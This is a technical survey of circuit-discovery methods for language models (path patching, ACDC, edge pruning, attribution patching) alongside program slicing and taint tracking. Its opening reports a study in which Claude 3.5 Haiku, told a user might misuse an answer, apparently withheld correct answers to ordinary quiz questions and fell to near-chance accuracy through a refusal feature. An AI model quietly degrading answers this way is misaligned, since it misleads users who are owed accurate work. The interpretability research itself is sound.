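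Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a case in which this changed a model's answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent.

The researchers first checked whether the model still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, using a feature that normally becomes active on correct answers. After the harmful statements, this feature was weaker overall but still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93 percent of cases, so the model usually had the information it needed.

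Next, they considered whether attention heads still picked out the right answer and a later layer reversed the choice. In ordinary questions, certain heads attend to the correct option because a query feature for needing an answer matches the key feature for correctness. After a harmful statement, these heads often attended to the wrong option, so the problem arose at least partly in attention.

To find the cause, Goel and colleagues used Kamath and colleagues' method to split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. The normal match between the answer and correctness features remained. But a query feature associated with refusing a harmful request and offering an alternative also interacted with key features that detect harm, which lowered the scores. In a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random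 pairs. The refusal feature barely interacted with the correctness feature.

Steering the model's activations away from the refusal feature's direction restored accuracy to 93 percent. Steering only the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This is good evidence that the harmful statements changed the answers mainly by changing what these heads attended to.

Parts of the explanation are less certain. If the harm features on the right answer were the whole cause, suppressing the one the team had identified should also have restored accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening it on the wrong answer did raise accuracy, to 81 percent. The researchers suggest that several features may detect harm, and they found interactions with parts of the activations that their features don't capture. They present the work as preliminary.

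A score of 48.1 percent is about what guessing would give on questions with two options. This fits their description of attention scores that have become too similar for the heads to separate the options well. They also describe the behaviour as withholding the correct answer, but a model that reliably chose the wrong answer would score close to zero.

### Normalisation and expert routing

Normalisation can change the result of a test even when the stream's value along the tested direction stays the same. In the earlier example with a two-dimensional stream, a write perpendicular to the reader's direction cut what the reader received from 0.83 to 0.55. If the reader is a ReLU neuron that subtracts 0.6 from what it receives, it outputs 0.23 before that write and zero after it, so the component that made the write has switched the neuron off.

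Mixture-of-experts models have real branches. Instead of one large MLP, a layer has many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs, usually weighted by those scores. The calculations inside an expert are control-dependent on the router's choice, just as line 5 is control-dependent on line 4.

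An expert that didn't run can still matter, for the same reason as in Denning and Denning's example. Suppose the router picks one expert per token, and two experts have scores of 2.0 and 1.9. If an earlier component adds 0.2 to the lower score, the model runs a different expert, and every later layer may receive different input. Tracing values through the expert that ran won't show how close the choice was or what the other expert would have output. Activation patching can show this only if the analyst lets the router choose again after the patch.

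Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model that has about 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. For a given token, an analyst can therefore ignore most of the network, like code that did not run, but still has to measure how much each neuron in the remaining experts matters.

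## Extracting the part that produces an output: program slices and circuits

Def-use chains, aliases and control dependences each link one instruction to another. An analyst who wants to know why a program printed a wrong number needs every link that leads to that number. The instructions on those links form a slice. Interpretability researchers look for something similar in a neural network, called a circuit.

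### Weiser's slice

Earlier research had shown that experienced programmers slice programs in their heads while debugging. Weiser (1984), in *Program Slicing*, gave the idea a formal definition and an algorithm. The analyst chooses a slicing criterion, which is a statement and a set of variables to observe there. A slice is then any executable program that meets two conditions:

1. The analyst can produce it by deleting zero or more statements from the original.
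2. On every input for which the original program finishes, the slice also finishes and gives the chosen variables the same values at the chosen statement.

Every program is therefore a slice of itself, but the useful slices are small. Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest one. In his example, one branch of a program calls a long function and then sets `x` to 1. The smallest slice for `x` includes that assignment only if the function finishes, and no algorithm can determine whether every function finishes.

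Weiser's algorithm may return a slice that is larger than necessary. It works backwards through the program and keeps a list of relevant variables. In the nine-line program, only `out` is relevant at the end. Line 9 computes `out` from `e` and `d`, so `e` and `d` replace it on the list. Line 8 computes `e` from `buf` and `j`. Line 7 may have written the cell that line 8 reads, which makes `c` and `i` relevant, and line 6 then makes `a` relevant. This pass collects lines 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

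The pass misses line 4 because that line is a test, and tests don't write to variables. The algorithm adds every test that controls a line already in the slice, then uses the same method to trace the variables those tests read. Line 4 controls line 5 and reads `b`, which leads to line 2. The algorithm repeats both steps until it finds nothing new, and here the slice is the whole program.

Later tools get the same kind of result more directly from a program dependence graph. They start at the chosen statement, follow all data and control dependences backwards, and keep every statement they reach.

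An analyst who knows more about the run can get a smaller slice. A static slice has to be right for all inputs, while a dynamic slice includes only the dependences that occurred on a particular run.

| Slice for `out` | Lines |
|---|---|
| Static, nothing known about `i` and `j` | 1 to 9 |
| Static, `i` and `j` always differ | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
| Dynamic, `b` = 20, `i` and `j` differ | 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 |
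| Dynamic, `b` = 5, `i` and `j` differ | 3, 8, 9 |

The last slice gives the right output for its own run, but it omits the test that kept `d` at 0. An analyst who read only those three lines would conclude that `b` had nothing to do with the output. Omitted tests like this one often matter in debugging, for example when a program fails because it skipped a line that should have run.

Weiser also measured slices of 19 compilers that students had written. He took a slice for every statement that printed something and merged slices that differed by fewer than 30 statements. The merged slices were scattered through the code in runs that averaged about 12 consecutive statements, and few statements belonged to only one slice. About nine statements per program were in no slice. Most of these were in unfinished subroutines or in loops that computed statistics the program never printed.

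A slice from a dependence graph can also be too large because the graph records which variables appear in a formula, whether or not they affect the result. If line 6 were `c = 0 * a`, the graph would still connect `c` to `a`. *Abstract Program Slicing* (2016) describes this as a gap between how a slice is defined, by behaviour, and how it is usually computed, from syntax.

### Deleting lines and running the program again

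Analysts can avoid the dependence graph altogether by testing what happens without each line. Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2014), in *ORBS*, introduced observation-based slicing, which repeats the following steps:

1. Run the program on a set of test inputs and record the chosen variable's values.
2. Starting from the end of the program, delete a line. If the result doesn't compile, try deleting up to three neighbouring lines together.
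3. Run the shortened program. If the recorded values are the same as before, keep the deletion, and otherwise restore the text.
4. Continue through the program, and start again from the end until a full pass deletes nothing.

The method needs no knowledge of the programming language, so it works on programs that mix several languages. Binkley and colleagues applied it to two source files of bash, the default command shell on Linux, which no slicer they knew of could handle. The method deleted 9,417 of 10,804 lines, but it had to compile the program more than 42,000 times and took about six hours.

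The result depends heavily on the test inputs. Suppose the only test of the nine-line program has `b` = 20 and different values for `i` and `j`, so `out` is 1. In a language that lets line 5 stand without its condition, the method can delete line 4, because line 5 then always runs. It can also delete lines 2 and 3, leaving only lines 5, 8 and 9. If a second test had `b` = 5, the method would have to keep lines 2, 3 and 4. Binkley, Gold and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *ORBS and the limits of static slicing* that the method can only under-approximate the true slice, since no set of tests covers every input.

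Both approaches give a yes-or-no answer for each line. Lee, Binkley and colleagues instead measure the strength of each dependence in *Causal Program Dependence Analysis* (2021). They overwrite one value during a run, usually with a random replacement, and record which other values change. After many runs, they estimate how likely a change in one value is to change another, and how much of that effect is direct rather than passing through other values. If the replacements for `b` were nearly all above 10, the estimated effect of `b` on `d` would be close to zero, even though `d` depends on `b`.

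### Slicing a network in which everything is connected

Backward reachability is of little use on a transformer, because every component feeds every later one. GPT-2 small has 2,370 nodes on a 15-token prompt, and the prediction after the last token can depend on all but 196 of them (about 8 percent). Those 196 are the last layer's heads and MLP, and the logits, at the 14 earlier positions, because no later layer can carry their outputs to the last position. If we merge the positions, backward reachability excludes nothing.

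Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, faced this problem when they applied slicing directly to networks that classify images. In place of a yes-or-no dependence, their tool NNSlicer gives each neuron a contribution and keeps the neurons whose contributions matter enough. It works in three phases:

1. **Profiling:** run the whole training set through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
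2. **Forward analysis:** run the image of interest and record how far each activation differs from its average.
3. **Backward analysis:** start at the chosen output neurons and work back, giving credit to the neurons that feed them.

For a neuron n that adds up weighted inputs, the backward phase gives input i the local contribution:

contribution(i) = total(n) × Δy × wᵢ × Δxᵢ

Here total(n) is the credit n already has, wᵢ is the weight of the connection, and Δy and Δxᵢ are how much n and its input differ from their averages. Suppose n has a credit of 1 and an activation of 10, which is 3 above its average. Three inputs account for the difference, adding 4, −1.2 and 0.2. Their local contributions are 12, −3.6 and 0.6.

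NNSlicer drops the smallest contributions as long as their combined influence, relative to n's activation, stays below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.05, it can drop the 0.2, which is 2 percent of 10, but also dropping the −1.2 would exceed the threshold. The two remaining inputs receive credits of +1 and −1, because the tool keeps only the sign. It then repeats the calculation for the neurons that feed them.

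Zhang and colleagues used the slices to detect images that an attacker had altered to fool the network. Slices for these images differed from those for normal images with the same label, and a detector based on this difference found all the altered images in their tests, with a precision of 83 percent. They also cut a network down to the slice for a few chosen labels, and its accuracy stayed above 80 percent without further training. These results show that the slices contain useful information about how the network produced its output. But NNSlicer computes credit from the activations in one run and doesn't test the result by changing a neuron and running the network again. Observation-based slicing does run this kind of test, by changing a line of code and rerunning the program.

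### Path patching

Circuit researchers do make that check, usually by patching. Ordinary activation patching measures everything that follows from a change, which makes it hard to tell which components are connected directly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate the direct effect of one attention head on a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head's query. It takes four steps:

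1. Run the model on the original input and on an altered one, and record all activations.
2. Run the original input again, giving the sending head its value from the altered run and holding every other head at its original value.
3. Record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original input once more with that value at the receiver, let everything after the receiver respond normally, and measure the change in output.

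The two-unit network shows how path patching differs from activation patching. With p = 3 and q = 5, a third unit erases q, so a reader along (1, 0) receives 3. Raising q to 10 by activation patching doesn't change what the reader receives, because the third unit then erases 10. Path patching from the second unit to the reader holds the third unit at its old value, so the reader receives 6. The second unit therefore does have a direct connection to the reader, but the third unit normally cancels its effect.

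### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave "Mary" a higher score than "John" 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference between the two scores was 3.56.

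For the altered inputs, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice. This removed the information the task requires but kept the grammar. Setting a head's output to zero had given noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average output.

The search went backwards from the output, like Weiser's. The researchers path-patched every head's connection to the logits and found three heads that, when replaced, greatly reduced the score difference. These heads, called name movers, put an average of 59 percent of their attention on the correct name and copied it to the output. Two other heads did the reverse, so replacing them raised the difference.

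Next, the researchers looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". Path patching to the name movers' queries led to four inhibition heads. They continued in this way until they had 26 heads in seven groups:

| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
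| Induction | signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| Inhibition | make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name mover | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Like a slice, the table explains one output through the steps that lead to it. It doesn't cover other inputs, as a static slice would, and it covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place, and found that the model couldn't do the task when every MLP after the first layer was removed.

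### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph G, a set of normal inputs, a matching set of corrupted inputs and a threshold τ. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Let H be a copy of G, and sort its nodes from output to input.
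2. For each node, consider the edges that enter it one at a time.
3. Remove an edge temporarily by giving it the value from the corrupted run. Edges that H has already lost keep their corrupted values too.
4. Compare the predictions of G with those of H before and after the removal, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
5. If the removal increases the divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.

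The condition for dropping an edge is:

D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges on a task where the model completes a war's end date with a later year than its start. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC also recovered all five component types in their manual circuit.

ACDC works much like observation-based slicing. Both delete a piece, run what remains, keep the deletion if the result is close enough to the previous one, and continue from the reduced version. Observation-based slicing requires the recorded values to be identical, whereas ACDC accepts any change in the output smaller than a threshold τ. Many removals that each change the output by slightly less than τ can therefore add up to a large difference.

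ACDC's results also depend on which replacement values it uses. Conmy and colleagues tested it on small transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is certain. It did poorly with values from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. On the indirect-object task they preferred corrupted values, so an analyst can't choose one kind of replacement for every model. In one case, the order in which ACDC considered a node's incoming edges also changed the results.

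Testing edges separately becomes too slow for large models. CodeLlama-13B, for instance, has 3.88 million edges. Gradient methods estimate all the effects at once, at some cost in accuracy. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead treat the choice of edges as a training problem. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge from component j to component i a mask z between 0 and 1. Component i then receives:

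input(i) = sum over j of [z × (normal output of j) + (1 − z) × (corrupted output of j)]

If an edge's normal value is 5, its corrupted value is 1 and its mask is 0.75, it delivers 4. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a second loss term pushes the masks towards zero. The method draws each mask from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, which discourages values in between. After training, it rounds every mask and keeps the edges whose masks became 1.

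The receiving components now need different mixtures of earlier outputs, so the model can't keep one running total in the residual stream. It has to store every output separately, which takes more memory. The benefit is that training can account for how edges interact. On indirect-object sentences from 30 templates, edge pruning found a circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's, and it matched the model's predictions equally well.

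Bhaskar and colleagues also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B on true-or-false expressions, once with written instructions and once with worked examples in the prompt. Each circuit used less than 0.04 percent of the model's edges and performed about as well as the full model. The larger circuit contained 62.7 percent of the smaller one's edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

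All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead trained a single program to remove edges from GPT-2 small on 12 tasks, then applied it to seven new ones without further training. The program found working circuits for the new tasks, though these were larger than a separate search would give. With a little extra training on each task, the circuits shrank to between 290 and 700 edges.

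### How later work changed the indirect-object circuit

ACDC partly confirmed the manual circuit for the indirect-object task. Every head it found was among the original 26, but it missed some of them. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that ACDC fails to recover certain groups of heads and often takes hours. The paper's own method splits each value into the part that comes from a chosen source and the remainder, then uses formulas to carry both parts through the layers. This method takes seconds, can separate a head's role at different token positions, and is better than ACDC at finding the negative and supporting heads.

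Hsu and colleagues scored the methods by how well they recovered the manual circuits, which treats those circuits as the right answer. Wang and colleagues were more cautious and reported that their circuit failed the hardest of their tests. Later research also replaced some of the whole heads in their circuit with smaller parts, such as the narrow channels through which inhibition heads signal a name's position.

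Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small sometimes gets it wrong; the model's accuracy in that study was 79.7 percent. The manual circuit describes average behaviour, so it doesn't by itself explain the failures. The task has become a poor test of whether an AI system can discover circuits, because the answer is in the literature that models learn from. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows GPT-5 describing the name movers and inhibition heads as published results. GPT-5 credited the findings to Anthropic, though most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

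### When either of two parts is enough

Deletion tests have a weakness that affects programs and networks alike. This fragment is a shortened version of an example from Binkley and colleagues:

```
1  a = 0
2  b = 0
3  a = 1
4  b = 1
5  x = 5 / (a + b)
6  y = 1 if x > 0 else 2
```

The program sets `y` to 1. Deleting line 3 or line 4 alone doesn't change that, but deleting both makes the program divide by zero. An older method called critical slicing tests each deletion separately on the full program, then makes all the harmless ones together. In Binkley and colleagues' experiments, 26 of its 37 slices either didn't compile or gave the wrong values. Observation-based slicing avoids this error by testing each deletion on the already shortened program. Working from the bottom, it deletes line 4 and then has to keep line 3. If it worked from the top, it would keep line 4 instead. Either slice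 is correct, but neither shows that the other line would also have worked.

Backup name movers don't normally copy the name to the output, but they take over when researchers remove the regular name movers. An analyst who measures the final score after this removal will therefore underestimate the regular name movers' usual contribution. Studying only normal runs may mean overlooking the backups. Path patching to the logits avoids the underestimate because it holds the other heads fixed, so no later head can compensate.

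Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse redundancy by comparing components to logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. They built all three in a tiny transformer. Two heads send values to a ReLU unit, which receives their sum x:

- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
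- ADDER: ReLU(x)

A head sends 0 when corrupted. Otherwise it sends 1, except that head B sends 1.5 in the ADDER gate.

| Head A | Head B | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| normal | corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| corrupted | normal | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most circuit searches use noising, which starts with a normal run (the top row of the table) and corrupts one value at a time. Corrupting either head changes the AND and ADDER outputs, but the OR output stays at 1. Denoising starts with a corrupted run (the bottom row) and restores one normal value at a time. Restoring either head changes the OR and ADDER outputs, but the AND output stays at 0.

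ACDC with noising finds only one input of a two-input OR gate. It removes the first edge it tests because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. Edge pruning also keeps only one, because its training favours small circuits. Gradient estimates miss both, because they estimate the effect of each edge with the other still in place. Testing pairs of edges would reveal the redundancy, but GPT-2 small has more than 500 million pairs, and some gates may have more than two inputs.

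Chen and colleagues solve this by searching in both directions. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to ADDER gates. The two units that compute `d` in the threshold network would count as an ADDER gate because, with `b` at 20, they contribute 10 and −9, and patching each unit in either direction has an effect.

To find a complete circuit with ACDC, the researchers add the changes in divergence from noising and denoising, then compare the total with τ. They adapted edge pruning and a gradient method similarly. On GPT-2 small, removing the complete circuits damaged performance more than removing noising circuits with the same number of edges, as we would expect if the noising circuits had omitted backups. The complete circuits also varied less when the researchers repeated a search with different random settings.

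They did not reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. One input of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so a researcher who wants only a small working circuit gains little from the extra search. Finding the other input matters more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because cutting only one of two sufficient paths would leave it intact.

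The division into gates also depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits about the same size, but some labels may still be wrong.

On the indirect-object task, the OR gates almost always connected heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads fed one inhibition head, and any one of them was apparently enough. The AND gates mostly connected heads with different roles, as when an induction head needed both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The three name movers formed an ADDER gate at the output. Many of the other ADDER gates included MLPs, which the original circuit had left out.

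## Measuring how much an input matters: taint labels and gradients

Deleting lines from a program or patching edges in a network shows what an output depends on, but each test requires another run. Taint tracking follows labelled inputs through a single run of the program, and gradients estimate the effects of thousands of patches from one backward pass through the network. Both methods save a great deal of time but can miss a dependence that a direct test would find.

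### The rules of taint tracking

An analyst attaches labels to chosen inputs, called sources, and checks which labels arrive at chosen points in the program, called sinks. The sources might be the bytes of an untrusted file, and the sinks might be the sizes of the program's memory requests. As the program runs, the tool applies a rule to each instruction:

- **Copy:** the copy gets the labels of the original. A constant has no labels.
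- **Arithmetic:** the result gets the labels of every value that went into it.
- **Store:** the memory cell gets the labels of the stored value, which replace any labels it had before.
- **Load:** the loaded value gets the labels of the cell. Some tools also add the labels of the address.

DataFlowSanitizer (DFSan), a taint tracker in the LLVM compiler project, keeps its labels in shadow memory, a separate area with two bytes for every byte of the program's memory.

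Suppose an analyst gives `in[0]` the label A and `in[1]` the label B, then runs the nine-line program with `b` = 20 and `i` = `j` = 0.

| Line | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: `a = in[0]` | load | `a` has A |
| 2: `b = in[1]` | load | `b` has B |
| 5: `d = 1` | constant | `d` has no label |
| 6: `c = 2 * a` | arithmetic | `c` has A |
| 7: `buf[0] = c` | store | `buf[0]` has A |
| 8: `e = buf[0]` | load | `e` has A |
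| 9: `out = e + d` | arithmetic | `out` has A |

The tool doesn't need an alias analysis, because the addresses are known during the run. With `j` = 1, line 8 loads from an unlabelled cell, and `out` correctly ends up without label A. But label B doesn't reach `out` in any run, because `b` influences it through an implicit flow.

### Overtainting and undertainting

A tool overtaints when it reports a dependence that doesn't exist. Here is a small case:

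```
y = x * 2
z = y & 1
```

The second line keeps only the lowest bit of `y`, which is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Since `y` is always even, `z` is always 0, yet the arithmetic rule gives `z` the label of `x`. Each rule is correct for its own instruction, and the error comes from combining them. *Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives another example, where a program computes `s = a + b` and then `t = s - b`. `t` always equals `a`, but it also carries the label of `b`.

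Undertainting is the opposite error, in which a value loses its label although the input still influences it. Implicit flows and table lookups can both cause this. For example, a program might capitalise text by using each letter as a position in a table of capitals. The table contains only constants, so the capitalised text has no labels unless the tool also passes each address's label to the value loaded from it. Doing so can make labels spread too far in other programs.

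Taint labels also don't record how much each input affects a result. *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients* (Ryan, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of adding `a * 8` to `b / 8`. The sum gets the labels of both inputs, although a change in `a` has about 64 times the effect of the same change in `b`.

### Derivatives for ordinary programs

Ryan and colleagues replace the labels with derivatives, which measure how much a value changes for each unit of change in a source. Calculus gives no useful derivative for whole-number operations such as `&`, whose results jump from one value to another. Their method, proximal gradient analysis (PGA), estimates one by trying nearby values. If an operation f receives x, and x has a derivative of dx with respect to the source, PGA proceeds as follows:

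1. Compute f at x + dx, x + 2dx and so on, up to x + 5dx.
2. Give each sample a cost of ½ × (distance from x)² − |change in f|.
3. Take the sample with the lowest cost. If it is i steps away, pass on the derivative [f(x + i·dx) − f(x)] / i.

The cost function favours samples that are close to x and change the result a lot. A function may respond differently to increases and decreases in its input, so PGA tracks one derivative for each direction.

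If `x` is 3 in the example above, `y` is 6 and has a derivative of 2, so the samples for the second line are 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. All of them give `z` = 0, and PGA correctly gives `z` a derivative of 0. If the first line multiplied by 3 instead, `y` would be 9 and `z` would be 1. The first sample, 12, would change `z` to 0, so the derivative would be −1.

PGA gets the first case right because the derivative from one operation sets the step size for the next. With a step of 1, it would have tried `y` = 7, which can't occur, and reported a false dependence. Ryan and colleagues tested a version that rounds every derivative to 0 or 1, and it was less accurate on all seven test programs.

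Five samples are sometimes too few. Suppose a program divides x by 8 and discards the remainder. At x = 0, the samples 1 to 5 all give 0, so PGA would report no influence, though raising x to 8 would change the result.

The remaining rules resemble those for taint. A derivative moves through shadow memory along with its value. When an address depends on the source, PGA gives the loaded value a placeholder derivative of 1 if it doesn't already have one. In the nine-line program, moving `j` from 0 to 1 lowered `out` from 7 to 1, but PGA would report a derivative of 1 with respect to `j`. PGA's answer for `a` is correct, since the derivative becomes 2 on line 6 and stays 2 through to `out`.

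PGA is weakest at branches. If a sample would change the result of a test, PGA sets the derivative to 0 instead of running the other side of the branch to find out what happens. When `b` is 11, for example, trying `b` = 10 would reverse the test on line 4, so PGA reports that `b` has no influence on `out`, as taint tracking does.

### Testing PGA on seven programs

Ryan and colleagues built PGA into the LLVM compiler by modifying DFSan, so their version needs source code. They see no obstacle to a version for binaries. They compared PGA with DFSan on seven programs that read compressed files, images, PDFs, XML and executables. They treated every byte of the input file as a source and every branch condition as a sink.

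To find the true dependences, they set each byte to 0 and to 255, flipped each of its eight bits in turn, and recorded which branch conditions received different values. They counted only runs that followed the same path as the original, which removed implicit flows from the comparison.

| Program | DFSan precision | DFSan recall | DFSan F1 | PGA precision | PGA recall | PGA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
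| minigzip | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| djpeg | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| mutool | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| xmllint | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| objdump | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| strip | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| size | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

F1 rose by 20 points on average and by up to 33 (on djpeg, before rounding). The gain came entirely from precision, which rose by about 30 points on average, while recall fell by about 11. An analyst who wants a short list of influential bytes would probably prefer PGA, but one who needs to avoid missing dependences might still choose taint tracking. Neither score covers dependences like the one between `b` and `out`.

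The team also looked at 21 known security flaws. PGA connected the attacker's input to the vulnerable instruction in 19 of them, and taint tracking did so in 17. The taint tools crashed on two flaws because they labelled so much that they ran out of labels. Both methods missed another two because the input influenced the instruction through an implicit flow.

The size of a derivative helps find new bugs. In djpeg, which decodes JPEG images, the derivative with respect to one input byte grew from 1 to 2,040 by the time it reached a shift operation, and changing that byte caused an overflow there. Ryan and colleagues found 22 bugs by altering the bytes with the largest derivatives. A similar search guided by taint labels found 15 of them. PGA took about 3 percent longer than DFSan for a single source, but the prototype must rerun the program for each additional source.

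### Learning the dependence from many runs

Neutaint, a tool by She and colleagues, has no rules for individual instructions. They used a fuzzer, a program that generates altered inputs, to collect about 2,000 runs of each program they studied. Then they trained a small neural network to predict from the input bytes which branches the program takes. They measure a byte's influence by summing the absolute gradients of all the predicted branches with respect to that byte.

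They tested whether the top 5 percent of bytes fell in the parts of a file that define its structure, such as headers, assuming that these parts mostly determine what the program does. On average, 68 percent of those bytes did, 10 points better than the best of three taint trackers. The analysis was also about 40 times faster than that tracker with a graphics processor and 10 times faster without one.

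Neutaint does much worse at connecting individual bytes with individual branches, and its F1 score in Ryan and colleagues' test was never above 0.12. But when they ranked bytes by overall influence on four programs, Neutaint averaged 64 percent accuracy and PGA 44 percent. Three of the researchers worked on both tools, and they regard the tools as complementary. Neutaint summarises many runs, while PGA describes a single run in detail.

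A network trained on inputs and outcomes could learn that `b` affects `out` if the training runs include values of `b` on both sides of 10. But Neutaint measures influence by the gradient at one input, and a network that has learned the threshold well has a gradient near zero at `b` = 20.

### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Circuit researchers also use gradients, because patching each component of a large model separately takes too long. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each one would need a separate run.

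Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a faster substitute. Suppose a component's activation is a in the normal run and a + δ in the other run, and let M be the score as a function of that activation. Patching changes the score by M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion gives:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient of M at a, and the matrix H contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

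estimated change = g · δ

Attribution patching takes two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the gradients for every component. It doesn't need a separate run for each component because it carries derivatives backwards from one score to many components, whereas PGA carries them forwards from one source to many sinks.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the idea to edges and calls it edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores the edge from component u to component v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. The same three passes score every edge in the model.

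### Where the gradient is flat

The estimate is exact when the score is a linear function of the activation, but it can miss an effect entirely when the function is nonlinear. In the threshold network, where d = ReLU(b − 10) − ReLU(b − 11), moving `b` from 15 to 5 changes `d` from 1 to 0. But at 15 both units are active and their slopes of 1 and −1 cancel, so the gradient is 0 and the attribution patching estimate is 0 × (5 − 15) = 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

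Taint tracking misses this dependence in the branching program for a different reason. It would find the dependence in the threshold network, because the arithmetic rule gives `d` the label of `b`. Taint tracking wouldn't help much on a transformer, because the same rule would give the prediction the label of every earlier token.

Integrated gradients, a method developed for measuring how much each part of an input matters, averages the gradient at several points between the two values. On the threshold network, the result depends on the points:

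| Points | Values of `b` | Average gradient | Estimated change in `d` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point only | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Five midpoints | 14, 12, 10, 8, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten midpoints | 14.5, 13.5, … 5.5 | 0.1 | −1 |

The function slopes only between 10 and 11. Five midpoints miss that interval, but one of the ten, 10.5, falls inside it. At exactly 10, the first ReLU is at its corner, where software normally uses a slope of 0. If `b` started at 5000, the analyst would need about 5,000 evenly spaced points to be sure of sampling the slope.

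Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this method with EAP and called the result EAP-IG. They run the model on blends of the two inputs' token embeddings, e for the normal input and e′ for the other one. The score of an edge is:

score(u → v) = (change in u's output) · (1/m) × [sum over k = 1 to m of the gradient at v's input, with embeddings e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)]

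They use m = 5, although 20 to 300 points are more usual for integrated gradients. Their points are at the ends of equal steps, not the middles. On the threshold network, this gives `b` = 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15. At 11, the first unit has a slope of 1 and the second is at its corner, so the software computes a gradient of 1. The average is 0.2 and the estimated change is −2, twice the true change. Using few points can therefore overestimate the effect of a sharp step as well as miss it.

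EAP-IG solves another problem with flat gradients. Many researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence between the patched and normal predictions. In the normal run, this divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and plain EAP gives every edge a score of 0. EAP-IG avoids this because its blended inputs produce nonzero gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers often judge the finished circuit by KL divergence too, which is a further reason to use it with EAP-IG.

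### How well the estimates match real patching

Syed and colleagues compared the two kinds of scores in a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two on average. For the edge with the largest error, they gradually moved the activation from its normal value to its corrupted one. The score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

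Even so, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits already identified by hand on two of three tasks. Selecting edges evidently requires less accuracy than measuring their effects. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to remove most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

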